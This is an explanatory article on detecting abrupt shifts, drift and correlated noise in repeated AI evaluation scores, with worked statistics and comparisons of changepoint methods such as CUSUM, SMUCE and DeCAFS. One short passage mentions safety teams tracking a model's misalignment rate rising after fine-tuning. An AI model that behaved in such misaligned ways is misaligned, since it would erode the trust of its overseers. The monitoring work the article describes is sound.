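# Detecting abrupt shifts in AI metrics under correlated noise and slow drift

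## What is the difference between a shift, a drift and a fluctuation?

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a series of measurements changes abruptly. Researchers use it on gene-expression data, climate records and market prices. It also suits AI systems, because people now measure the same system repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers update their models under unchanged names and businesses retrain them for special purposes. Either kind of change can alter behaviour that nobody meant to affect. A score may therefore fall because the system has got worse, or only because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

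In an invented example, a team gives a language model 50 tasks a day and records the percentage it solves. Over the first ten days the scores are 58, 64, 50, 62, 56, 66, 54, 60, 52 and 62. Over the next ten they are 48, 56, 60, 50, 44, 56, 52, 46, 58 and 50. The scores go up and down throughout, but they average 58.4 over the first ten days and 52.0 over the last ten.

The scores could show a shift, a drift or a fluctuation. If it was a shift, something happened after day 10 and the model lost about six points overnight. If it was a drift, the model declined slowly, roughly along a straight line from 60 to 50. If it was a fluctuation, the model never changed and had a run of low scores by chance. The sum of squared distances between the scores and the fitted line is 510 for a step, 545 for a slope and 715 for a flat line. The step fits best, but it can never fit worse than a flat line, because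 it has an extra height to adjust and a free choice of date.

### Level, jump, drift and noise

The *level* is the average score the system would get on a given day if the team could repeat that day's test without limit. Nobody observes it directly. A *jump*, or shift, is an abrupt change in the level between one measurement and the next, and a *changepoint* is the time at which a jump happens. *Drift* is a slow change in the level, with no single moment at which it happens. *Noise* is the difference between the measured score and the level, and a *fluctuation* is a rise or fall in the score caused by noise alone. A *regression* is a real worsening of the monitored system, usually a downward jump but sometimes a long downward drift.

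Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, combine these pieces in a model that comes down to two lines:

measurement today = level today + noise today

level today = level yesterday + small random step + jump

The jump is zero on almost every day. The small random steps make the level a *random walk*, which means that each step is independent of the ones before it and nothing pulls the level back to where it started. The variances of independent steps add up, so if the daily step has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the level typically moves 0.5 × √d points in d days. That is 2.7 points after a month and 5 points after 100 days.

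Noise can also be *autocorrelated*, meaning that each measurement's error tends to resemble the errors just before it. If half of each error carries over to the next day, an error of 8 points adds 4 points the next day, 2 the day after, then 1, whereas a drift step changes the level permanently. There is some reason to expect autocorrelation in real systems. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports the results of querying one fixed version of GPT-4o every three hours for about three months. There was no significant trend, but about a fifth of the variance followed regular cycles.

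A jump differs from a drift step mostly in size. Romano and colleagues note that at a changepoint it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the move was the jump and how much was that day's ordinary step, so by convention they assign all of it to the jump. This choice matters little when jumps are large. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an overnight move of six points is twelve times that size and would be easy to recognize as a jump if the level were visible, but the noise hides the level.

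Much of the AI literature uses "drift" more loosely. Kaplan uses "disposition drift" for any change in a model's stable tendencies, sudden or slow. If a provider replaces a model overnight with one that behaves worse, Kaplan would call the change drift, though in the statistical sense it is a shift.

### What people monitor

The most familiar series is a score on a set of test questions. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them daily, on about 105 small tasks, such as naming a bird or decoding a cipher. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the scores moved enough to reorder the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat its GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. No model rose or fell consistently. The paper still suggests that models may be both improving and degrading after release, but unchanged models could produce much the same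 pattern of scores.

Other monitors record finer detail than whether an answer is right or wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that models gave to a single next token (a word or piece of a word). It logged them hourly at 189 commercial access points for more than four months.

During training, the series usually tracked is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss should fall over a normal run, so a flat line is the wrong baseline. Benchmark scores measured during training also fluctuate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines a benchmark's noise as its random variability between training steps.

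Safety teams also track how often a model does something it should not, and these rates are often very low. In Kaplan's example, a misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Although the measured rate more than doubled, it is not obvious that the model's behavior has changed.

### How noisy a score has to be

Part of the noise in a score follows from the number of tasks alone. Give each task 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it does not, and suppose the model solves a randomly drawn task with probability p. A task's score then lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Over N independent tasks the variances add up to Np(1 − p). Dividing the total by N, to turn it into a pass rate, divides the variance by N². The standard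 deviation of the score is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/N)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard error for pass-or-fail questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of questions, and suggests reporting it beside every score. For 50 tasks and a true pass rate of 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7.0 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

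The twenty invented scores scatter around their average of 55.2 with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, slightly less than the seven points the formula predicts for a model that never changed. The gap of 6.4 points between the two halves is about twice its standard deviation of 3.1. That would be fairly persuasive if someone had named day 10 in advance, but the reader who believes in the jump picked the date after looking at the chart. Anyone who searches a series for its best dividing line will find gaps of this size much more often than the usual significance tables suggest, so chance remains a good explanation.

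The same arithmetic makes the GardenBench rankings less surprising. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and by the formula each score could have up to about 4.3 points of noise. Two models that close together would often trade places even if neither changed. Two DeepSeek models had the widest swings. They cannot read images, so they took only the 35 or so text tasks, for which the formula gives about 6 points of noise. Some of the swings may still reflect real changes, but they are not evidence of any.

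How much Kaplan's misalignment rates fluctuate by chance depends on how many answers they are based on. With 1,000 answers before the fine-tuning and 1,000 after, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points, so a rise of 0.5 points is unremarkable. With 5,000 answers each time, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 points, and the same rise is hard to attribute to chance. These figures assume that the answers are independent and that the AI model grading them makes no mistakes.

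### Reusing the same tasks

The formula assumes new tasks every day. Many monitors reuse the same tasks, and in that case the formula overestimates the day-to-day noise. A model solves some tasks every time and others never, and those tasks add nothing to the variation between runs.

Suppose that of 50 fixed tasks the model always solves 20, never solves 12 and solves the other 18 half the time. The mean score is (20 + 9)/50, or 58%, as before. The 32 tasks that it always or never solves contribute no variance. Each of the other 18 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the variance of the score is 18 × 0.25/50² = 0.0018, and its standard deviation is 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 for 50 freshly drawn tasks.

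*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance into prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Miller makes the same division. In the example, prediction noise is 4.2 points and data noise is 5.5, and their squares add up to the square of the total, 7.0. Reusing the same tasks every day turns the data noise into a constant error, which someone watching only for changes can ignore.

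That holds until the tasks change. If the team replaces all 50 with another random 50, the constant error changes, and the expected score moves by an amount with a standard deviation of about 7.8 points. The chart then shows a real jump in the level on a known date, even though the model has not changed. Wang also warns that when a training curve is measured on the same questions throughout, the only noise it shows is prediction noise, so its smoothness does not indicate how the model would do on other questions.

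Repeat runs of real models show this mixture of stable and unstable tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build websites, the same model attempted 980 tasks twice, and 113 of them (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail, even though the model ran at temperature 0, which should make it choose the most likely next token every time. The invented set of 50 tasks would flip 18% of the time, so it is, if anything, less stable than the real one. Pass rates for small groups of tasks still varied widely between the real runs. On one project, the pass rate went from 30% in one run to zero in the other.

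*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on a fixed set of 500 software problems. One agent averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, about half of the 2.2 points that the formula for fresh tasks would give. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a factor of two. The paper estimates that five attempts by this agent would all succeed on 49% of the problems and all fail on 24%, which leaves about 27% with mixed results.

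Some designers deliberately choose questions that a model answers inconsistently. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, put 2,336 questions to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 four times each and found that the model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. The daily monitor uses 78 questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Averages over such questions are the noisiest, but a small loss of ability should show up in them first.

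### Looking back and raising alarms

A changepoint test can either look back over a finished series to estimate how many jumps it contains and when they happened, or raise an alarm while the data are still arriving. The method of Romano and colleagues does the first, so it can use the data on both sides of every possible changepoint. A live monitor can use only the data collected so far, and each day it must either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence.

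Either way there are two kinds of mistake. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) poses the problem as a choice between two hypotheses: the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, are the same as before, or they are not. A false alarm reports a change that did not happen, and a missed change is a real one that the test fails to report. (A change in this sense need not be a regression, since updates can also improve a model.)

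Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose the team with 50 fresh tasks a day raises an alarm whenever the score is 50% or lower. If the true pass rate stays at 58%, there will be a false alarm about one day in six, and people will soon stop reading the alerts. Lowering the threshold to 42% cuts false alarms to about six a year. But if the true pass rate then falls by six points, the alarm will sound on only one day in ten, so the regression will typically run for more than a week before anyone is alerted.

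Kaplan's instrument deals separately with mistaking noise for a change and missing a real change. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which shows how much apparent change is only noise. When the instrument detects nothing, it also reports how large a change it could have missed. Far fewer monitors publish this second number, and without it "no change found" could mean either that the model is stable or that the test is too weak to detect a change.

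### A hypothetical monitor

Suppose a team runs its test for 365 days, with 50 fresh tasks a day and a true pass rate that starts at 58%. The sampling noise is 7 points, which follows from the formula. Because the tasks are new each day, sampling errors on different days are independent. The level also drifts as a random walk whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. That value is an assumption, and a different one would change what the monitor can detect. A pass rate has to stay between 0 and 100%, so it cannot follow a random walk indefinitely, but the approximation is tolerable over a year that starts near the middle of the scale. The sampling noise changes little with the level, from 7.1 points at a pass rate of 48% to 6.6 at 68%.

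Day-to-day changes in the score are mostly noise. The difference between two successive daily scores has a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so the score falls by ten points or more on at least one day in six even without a regression. Drift matters more over the whole year, because the level typically ends up 9.6 points from where it began.

Averaging over several days reduces noise, but drift limits how long the average can usefully be. The average of w days has noise of 7/√w points, while the level typically moves by 0.5 × √w points over those days. The two are equal at 14 days, when each is about 1.9 points. Beyond about two weeks, a longer average adds more uncertainty from drift than it removes from noise.

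## Why does correlated noise produce false changepoints?

Averaging the scores of w days divides the noise by √w only if the errors on different days are independent. Changepoint tests compare averages, so they rely on the same rule. When errors carry over from one day to the next, averages fluctuate more than the rule predicts, and a test can flag an ordinary run of bad days as a drop in the level.

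### Comparing the averages before and after a date

The standard test for a single jump takes a candidate date and compares the average score before it with the average after it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, give the formula for n scores, of which the first τ come before the date:

C = √(τ(n − τ)/n) × |average before − average after|

This is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic. The square root puts all dates on the same scale, since a gap between two averages of many points is better evidence than the same gap between two averages of few points. If the level never changes and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, then C/σ has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96 at any given date.

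For the twenty invented scores, the gap at day 10 is 6.4 points and the square root is 2.24, so C is 14.3. C squared is 205, which is how much the sum of squared errors falls when a step is fitted instead of a flat line (715 − 510). Dividing C by the sampling noise of 7 points gives 2.04, just over the limit for a date chosen in advance.

A team that did not know the date would compute C at all 19 possible dates and keep the largest value. That value is 14.31, at day 10, only slightly above the 14.25 at day 13. In a series of this length with independent noise and no change, the largest C/σ exceeds 2.04 about a third of the time.

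The search therefore needs a higher threshold. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz derive a simple one, 2 log n for C²/σ², by adding up the risk of a false alarm at every date. For a year of daily scores that is 11.8, compared with 3.84 for a single date chosen in advance. This threshold is stricter than necessary because neighboring dates share almost all their data, so their chances of a false alarm overlap. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz suggest simulating many series without a change and setting the threshold from the results. In such simulations, false changepoints cluster near the two ends of the series, where one of the averages uses few scores, so ruling out very short segments lowers the threshold.

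Some tests also vary the width of the window around each date. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (Gavioli-Akilagun and Fryzlewicz, 2024) gives a threshold for C/σ for these tests. The threshold grows roughly like √(2 log n) and is slightly lower when a test tries fewer widths.

All these thresholds allow for the search, but they assume independent errors. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) write in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* that most methods for live data make the same assumption, and that on correlated data these methods give more false positives or take longer to detect a change.

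### How much carry-over inflates an average

In AR(1) noise, each error is a fraction φ of the previous error plus a fresh random shock with standard deviation σ_ν. Counting everything that carries over, each shock adds 1 + φ + φ² + …, or 1/(1 − φ), times its own size to the sum of the errors. When φ is 0.5, that is twice its size. Over a long stretch of m days the sum therefore has a variance of about mσ_ν²/(1 − φ)², and dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

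σ_ν²/(m(1 − φ)²)

The variance of a single error, σ², stays the same from day to day, so σ² = φ²σ² + σ_ν², which means that σ_ν² = (1 − φ²)σ². Substituting this gives

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

If daily errors were independent, the variance of the mean of m scores would be σ²/m. When the errors follow a first-order autoregressive process with correlation φ between consecutive days, that variance is 3 times as large for φ = 0.5 and 9 times as large for φ = 0.8. Ninety days of scores then estimate the level only as precisely as 30 independent days would for φ = 0.5, or 10 for φ = 0.8.

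Statisticians call m times this variance, for large m, the *long-run variance*. Chan (2021), in *Optimal Difference-Based Variance Estimators in Time Series*, defines it for noise of any form, not only AR(1), as the variance of an error plus its covariances with all earlier and later errors.

C compares two averages, so its variance grows by the same factor. If φ is 0.5 and the team still divides by σ, C/σ has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, instead of 1. The limit of 1.96 is therefore 1.13 standard deviations from zero, and C/σ crosses it 26% of the time even when the series has no shift. When φ is 0.8, the limit is 0.65 standard deviations from zero and the false-positive rate is 51%.

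Searching over dates makes this worse, even with a threshold that allows for the search. Chan describes a CUSUM-type test that covers every date. Its threshold of 1.358 gives 5% false positives if the user divides by the correct long-run variance. The last column of the table shows the false positive rate in a long series if the user divides by the ordinary variance instead.

| φ | Variance of an average, relative to independent errors | False positives, date named in advance | False positives, all dates searched |
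|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% | 99% |

*Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) also reports simulations of 200-point series with autocorrelation φ of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Tests that assumed independence gave far too many false positives as φ rose, and a CUSUM test that corrected for correlation still gave too many at 0.8.

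The inflation is smaller in short series, because some of the carry-over falls outside the average. Suppose the twenty invented scores had the same daily noise of 7 points, but half of each error carried over to the next day. The gap between two adjacent ten-day averages would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points instead of 3.1. A gap of at least 6.4 points would appear by chance about 19% of the time, even if the date were chosen in advance.

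### The well-log data

Romano and colleagues demonstrate the problem on about 4,000 measurements of rock structure from a probe moving down a borehole. An analyst wants to find the jumps that should appear in the signal where the probe passes from one layer of rock to another. The measurements also wander visibly between these jumps, which suggests that the errors are correlated, the level itself moves, or both.

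They first applied wild binary segmentation, a standard method that computes CUSUM statistics on many stretches of the series, splits the series at the largest one and repeats the process on each part. They used a version of the Schwarz information criterion, which balances fit against the number of changepoints, to decide when to stop. With a constant level and independent noise, this combination is known to find the right number of changepoints in a long enough series. Here it found far too many, and other standard algorithms gave similar results.

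In a second analysis, the researchers minimized the squared error with a penalty for each changepoint, and raised that penalty to allow for autocorrelation. The result was better but still had noticeably too many changepoints. They then ran their own algorithm, DeCAFS, which models correlated noise and a drifting level together. With its default settings, it produced what they call a much more reasonable segmentation.

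"Too many" is judged by eye from the chart, because there is no list of the true boundaries. The comparison also doesn't show why DeCAFS did better. DeCAFS allows for drift as well as correlation, and if the level drifts between layers, a penalty that accounts only for correlated noise would not have been quite right.

### Raising the penalty

Raising the penalty is the simplest remedy for a method that keeps the level constant between jumps. A false step reduces the squared error by C², and correlation multiplies the typical size of C² by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), so it makes sense to multiply the penalty by the same factor. With independent errors, a common penalty is 2σ² log n, or 578 for a year of daily scores with a noise standard deviation of 7 points. If φ is 0.5, the penalty should be about 1,735. The drawback is that a real step then has to be √3 times as large to be detected.

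Part of that loss is unavoidable. Stronger autocorrelation leaves less information in the data about where the changes are (*Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data*, 2016). In the simulations of Romano and colleagues, raising the penalty worked surprisingly well until φ exceeded about 0.5, then fell behind DeCAFS.

Strong correlation can also make a jump easier to detect, but raising the penalty doesn't take advantage of this. Neighboring errors are nearly equal, so they mostly cancel in the difference between two consecutive scores, and a jump stands out. When the correlation between neighboring errors, φ, is 0.8, the noise in that difference has a fifth of the variance it would have if the errors were independent.

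### Estimating the long-run variance

Setting the higher penalty requires either a value for φ or a direct estimate of the long-run variance, which doesn't assume AR(1) noise. For the direct estimate, Dette, Schüler and Vetter (2018), in *Multiscale change point detection for dependent data*, divide the series into blocks of k points, average each block, and take the differences between neighboring averages. The estimate is k/2 times the mean squared difference. A constant level cancels out of every difference, and a jump affects only one or two of them.

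Dette and colleagues put this estimate into SMUCE, an existing method that looks for the step function with the fewest jumps compatible with the local averages of the data. Its setting α is meant to limit the probability of finding too many jumps. The team simulated 1,000 series for each kind of noise, each with 1,000 points and five real jumps, and used blocks of ten.

When each error contained 30% of the previous day's shock, the variance of a long average was only 1.55 times what independence would give. But with α at 0.5, the original SMUCE found the right number of jumps in 7% of series, compared with 95% for the corrected version. With α at 0.1, the figures were 62% and 60%. In a harder test, each error contained between 60% and 90% of each of the previous four shocks, which raised the variance of averages nearly fivefold. The original SMUCE found at least three jumps too many in every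 series, and with α at 0.1 its count was off by about 44 on average. With α at 0.5, the corrected version was right in 81% of series and usually missed one jump in the rest.

The correction can reduce accuracy when noise is only weakly correlated. When each error contained only 10% of the previous shock and α was 0.1, the original method was right in 98% of series and the corrected one in 88%, because the corrected one missed more real jumps. The corrected method generally did best with α at 0.5 or higher. An α of 0.5 nominally allows it to find too many jumps in half of all series, but it did so in less than 2%, so α is a poor guide to the real error rate.

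Even a correct long-run variance describes averages only over windows much longer than the time the noise stays correlated. Gavioli-Akilagun and Fryzlewicz therefore exclude narrow windows when the noise is correlated, and increase the minimum width as the series gets longer.

### Fitting the jumps and the correlation together

*Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2022) presents a method that avoids estimating the long-run variance. The method starts by computing CUSUM statistics on many stretches of the series and using them to rank possible changepoints. In a long series, real jumps produce much larger values than noise does, so the ranked list should contain a sharp drop where the real jumps end. There can also be a sharp drop between large real jumps and smaller ones, so the method keeps several of the largest drops, five by default. Each drop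 marks the end of a candidate set of changepoints.

The second part, the "gappy Schwarz algorithm", starts from the largest set of changepoints. It fits a separate level to each segment and predicts each score from the scores just before it to account for the correlation. It then removes the changepoints that are not in the next smaller set and checks whether the fit gets worse by more than the Schwarz penalty. If it does in every part of the series, the algorithm stops and keeps the larger set. Otherwise it moves to the smaller set and repeats the check.

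Cho and Fryzlewicz tested the method on 1,000 simulated series in each of 13 scenarios, and ran every scenario again without jumps. The table shows two scenarios with AR(1) noise and 2,000 points. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the 15 jumps were between 2 and 4 in size. SNCP, another published method, scales its test by the variation in the data, so it needs no estimate of the long-run variance.

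| Method | False changepoints in series without jumps, φ = 0.5 | The same, φ = 0.9 | Exactly 15 found when there were 15, φ = 0.5 | The same, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Fryzlewicz | 0% | 0% | 98% | 32% |
| Dette and colleagues (α = 0.05) | 2% | 94% | 17% | 1% |
| DeCAFS | 2% | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| SNCP (5% level) | 4% | 26% | 81% | 0.3% |

At φ = 0.5, Cho and Fryzlewicz's gappy method and DeCAFS both do well. At φ = 0.9, neither is clearly better. The gappy method never found a false changepoint in a series without jumps, but it found too few changepoints in half of the series with 15 jumps. DeCAFS found the right number far more often, but it reported changes in more than half of the series without jumps, even though its assumption of AR(1) noise was correct. (Cho and Fryzlewicz ran it in a form adapted to a constant level.) A team that has to investigate every alarm would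 probably prefer the gappy method, while a team most concerned about missing regressions might choose DeCAFS.

Short series are harder, and many AI monitors have no more than 150 points. With 150 points and φ at 0.5, the gappy method detected false changepoints in 7% of unchanged series, DeCAFS in 19% and SNCP in 37%.

The methods also disagree on real data. Cho and Fryzlewicz analyzed 20 years of daily nitrogen dioxide readings from Marylebone Road in London, after removing seasonal and weekly patterns. Their method found 8 changepoints, Dette and colleagues' method found 4, and DeCAFS found 14, including two on consecutive days. All three found a change on 18 March 2020, five days before the national Covid lockdown. Only Cho and Fryzlewicz's method found one in late March 2019, shortly before London introduced its Ultra Low Emission Zone. That is some evidence in its favor, but nobody knows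 the correct number of changepoints.

### Why the noise is hard to measure

All these corrections require an estimate of the noise, which in turn requires knowing where the jumps are. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) notes that the standard estimates of correlation get worse when the dates of the changes are unknown, because the analyst can't subtract the right level from each segment.

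A jump left in the data looks like strong correlation. Suppose the errors are independent and the level falls by 2σ halfway through a long series. Most scores in the first half are above the overall average and most in the second half are below it, so neighboring scores resemble each other. The measured variance doubles to 2σ², and the measured correlation between consecutive scores is 0.5. Treating this as AR(1) noise means multiplying the measured variance by (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3, which gives a long-run variance of 6σ², six times the true value.

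A larger jump can be harder to detect because it also increases a classical variance estimate. Chan simulated series of 200 points in which the level rose a fifth of the way through and fell back near the end. With a classical estimate, the chance of detecting the change did not keep rising with the size of the jump. Chan's estimator combines scores several steps apart, with weights that add up to zero, so a constant level cancels out and jumps have little influence on the result.

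Cho and Fryzlewicz found the same problem when choosing between a model with the correct jumps and one without any. If they estimated the correlation separately for each model, the model without jumps could fit the shifts as correlation. In one scenario, this method selected the model with jumps in 88% of series, but in only 20% when the jump dates were off by about five time points on average. Their algorithm instead estimates the correlation with the candidate jumps included and uses that estimate for both models, which raised both figures to 100%.

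Strong correlation causes the opposite error. When φ is 0.9, the long-run variance is 19σ², but the estimator of Dette and colleagues would average only about 3.5σ² with blocks of ten. Such blocks are too short to capture correlation this persistent, and neighboring block averages move together. This explains much of the 94% false-positive rate in the table. Longer blocks would reduce the bias, but they leave fewer differences to average and make a block more likely to contain a jump.

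The twenty invented scores are too few to tell a real jump from correlated noise. In blocks of five, their averages are 58.0, 58.8, 51.6 and 52.4. The long-run variance estimated from the differences between neighbouring averages is 44, close to the 49 expected from independent sampling noise, but almost all of it comes from the drop after day 10. That estimate is reasonable if the drop is noise, but if the drop is a real jump, the estimate from the remaining differences is only 1.6, which makes the drop unmistakable.

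Estimating the correlation from a period known to contain no change avoids the circularity. Fan and colleagues do this before they start monitoring for changes, and a team that keeps an unchanged copy of a model could create such a period. The period would have to be long, because with 100 daily scores and a true φ of 0.5, the estimate will typically fall between 0.33 and 0.67. That range puts the correction factor between 2 and 5.

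## How can one method model jumps, drift and correlated noise together?

A method that leaves out drift or correlated noise usually fits their effects with extra changepoints. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, give an example from the global temperature record. An apparent surge in the rate of warming after 1974 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for an autocorrelation of about 0.53. The surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

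DeCAFS (Detecting Changes in Autocorrelated and Fluctuating Signals) fits jumps, drift and AR(1) noise at the same time. It assigns a penalty to each and searches for the combination that accounts for the scores with the lowest total penalty.

### The model

Romano and colleagues describe the score on day t with three equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ + δₜ

εₜ = φεₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Here yₜ is the score, μₜ the level, ηₜ the drift step, δₜ the jump, εₜ the AR(1) noise and νₜ the shock to that noise. The drift steps and shocks are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ_η and σ_ν.

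The model assumes no distribution for the jumps, so they can be of any size and come at any time. The method therefore needs the penalty to keep it from using too many of them.

If σ_η is zero, the level stays constant between jumps, and if φ is zero, the errors are independent. The hypothetical monitor with 50 fresh tasks a day has φ = 0, σ_ν = 7 points and σ_η = 0.5 points.

DeCAFS keeps all three parameters fixed throughout the series, so it does not allow for an update that changes how consistent a model's answers are as well as its pass rate. *Changepoint detection in non-exchangeable data* (2021) compares DeCAFS with a model in which the variance and the dependence between neighboring points can change along with the mean at each changepoint.

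### The cost of a drift step, a shock and a jump

DeCAFS looks for the levels and jumps that make the scores most probable. For a normally distributed quantity x with standard deviation σ, minus twice the logarithm of the probability density is (x/σ)² plus a constant. Multiplying the probabilities of many independent steps and shocks therefore amounts to adding up squares, and the most probable explanation has the smallest sum. With a penalty β for each jump, the total to minimize is

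Σ(ηₜ/σ_η)² + Σ(νₜ/σ_ν)² + β × (number of jumps)

A choice of levels and jumps determines everything in this formula. The drift step is whatever part of the day's change in level is not a jump, and the shock is

νₜ = (yₜ − μₜ) − φ(yₜ₋₁ − μₜ₋₁)

The first day has no earlier error to compare with, so its term is (1 − φ²)(y₁ − μ₁)²/σ_ν².

The first sum penalizes drift. In the hypothetical monitor, a drift step of 0.5 points adds a penalty of 1 and a step of one point adds 4. Because the penalty grows with the square of the step size, many small steps add a much smaller penalty than one large step of the same total size.

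The second sum penalizes surprising errors. If errors are independent, a score 7 points from the level adds 1 to the sum and a score 14 points away adds 4. With φ at 0.5, the model expects half of each error to carry over to the next day and penalizes only the difference from that prediction. An error of −8 followed by one of −4 adds nothing on the second day, because half of −8 is −4. An error of −8 followed by +4 counts as a shock of 8 points. Treating a run of low scores as noise therefore brings a smaller penalty when errors carry over, which leaves less to gain from adding a jump.

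The third part is a penalty β for each jump, whatever its size. By default, β is 2 log n for a series of n scores, or 11.8 for a year of daily scores. The whole change in level on a day with a jump counts as part of the jump, so the penalty for a change is the smaller of β and the squared change divided by σ_η². The two are equal when the change is σ_η√β, which is 1.7 points for the monitor.

### Why correlated errors link neighboring segments

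A year of daily scores has 364 possible dates for a changepoint and 2³⁶⁴ possible sets of dates, a number with 110 digits. No computer can try them all. If errors are independent, a method called optimal partitioning finds the best set anyway. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give its central formula:

F(s) = minimum over t < s of [F(t) + C(t + 1, s) + β]

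F(s) is the lowest possible cost for the first s days, and C(t + 1, s) is the cost of fitting days t + 1 to s as one segment. If the last changepoint comes at t, the method has already found the best arrangement up to t, so to find F(s) it only has to compare the possible dates of the last changepoint. A year of scores takes 66,795 comparisons.

PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Killick and colleagues introduce, reduces the work by discarding candidate dates for the last changepoint. Suppose that on day s, the best arrangement with its last changepoint at t has a cost at least β higher than F(s). On every later day, the best arrangement with its last changepoint at s will then be at least as good as any with its last changepoint at t, so PELT never has to consider t again. The expected computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the series if the number of changepoints does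 too and some milder conditions hold.

Both methods require a segment's cost to depend on nothing outside that segment, but correlated errors violate this condition. Suppose φ is 0.5, so half of each day's error carries over to the next day. The last score before a jump is 64, and the first score after it is 50. If the new level is 46, today's error is 4. If the old level was 58, yesterday's error was 6, of which 3 carried over, so today's shock is 1. If the old level was 62, yesterday's error was 2, of which 1 carried over, so today's shock is 3. The new segment's cost therefore depends on the old segment's final level, which in turn depends on earlier scores and jumps.

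Drift alone would not cause this problem. A changepoint adds the same fixed penalty however far the level jumps, so if the errors were independent, the level at the end of the previous segment would not matter.

### Keeping a cost for every possible level

DeCAFS solves the problem by storing a curve for each day instead of a single number. The curve Qₜ(μ) gives the lowest possible cost of explaining the first t scores if the level on day t is μ. To extend it by one day, the algorithm considers every possible level u for the day before:

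Qₜ(μ) = minimum over u of [Qₜ₋₁(u) + min{(μ − u)²/σ_η², β} + ((yₜ − μ) − φ(yₜ₋₁ − u))²/σ_ν²]

The three terms are the penalties for everything up to yesterday, for moving the level from u to μ, and for today's shock. Because the formula includes both levels, it can account for correlated noise across a changepoint.

The first two invented scores are 58 and 64. With the hypothetical monitor's parameters, the curve after the first day is the parabola (μ − 58)²/49, with its lowest point at 58. The level may drift overnight, so for each possible level on the second day, we find the starting level that gives the lowest total penalty. This minimization turns the parabola into (μ − 58)²/49.25, which is slightly flatter because the drift variance of 0.25 adds to the noise variance of 49. Mathematicians call this operation an *infimal convolution*.

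The alternative is a jump, which costs 11.8 for any new level. The curve for the second day is the cheaper of the two plus the cost of the new score:

Q₂(μ) = min{(μ − 58)²/49.25, 11.8} + (μ − 64)²/49

The curve's lowest point is at 61, where its value is 0.37. Between 33.9 and 82.1 the best explanation has no jump, and outside that range it has one. The curve therefore consists of three pieces, each part of a parabola. The two scores so far are ordinary, but if the next ten were all close to 20, the piece to the left of 33.9 could become the best explanation, so the algorithm has to keep it until other pieces are lower everywhere.

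When φ is above zero, the squared shock contains the product of yesterday's level and today's. To avoid a search over both levels, Romano and colleagues rewrite this term as (φ/σ_ν²)(μ − u)² plus terms that each involve only one level. The update is then an infimal convolution again, and the weight on (μ − u)² is 1/σ_η² + φ/σ_ν² without a jump and φ/σ_ν² with one. If the monitor had the same 7 points of noise but φ were 0.5, these weights would be 4.014 and 0.014. The small weight is the only link left between the two segments after a jump. It disappears when φ is zero, and the calculation for a jump then starts from the lowest cost so far, as in optimal partitioning.

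### Pruning and tracing back

Each day can add pieces to the curve, so the algorithm needs a quick way to update them and remove the useless ones. The best level for yesterday never decreases as today's level increases. Romano and colleagues use this to prove that an infimal convolution keeps the pieces in the same order from left to right, although some may disappear. The algorithm can therefore transform each parabola separately, then go through the list once to remove any piece that is no longer the lowest anywhere.

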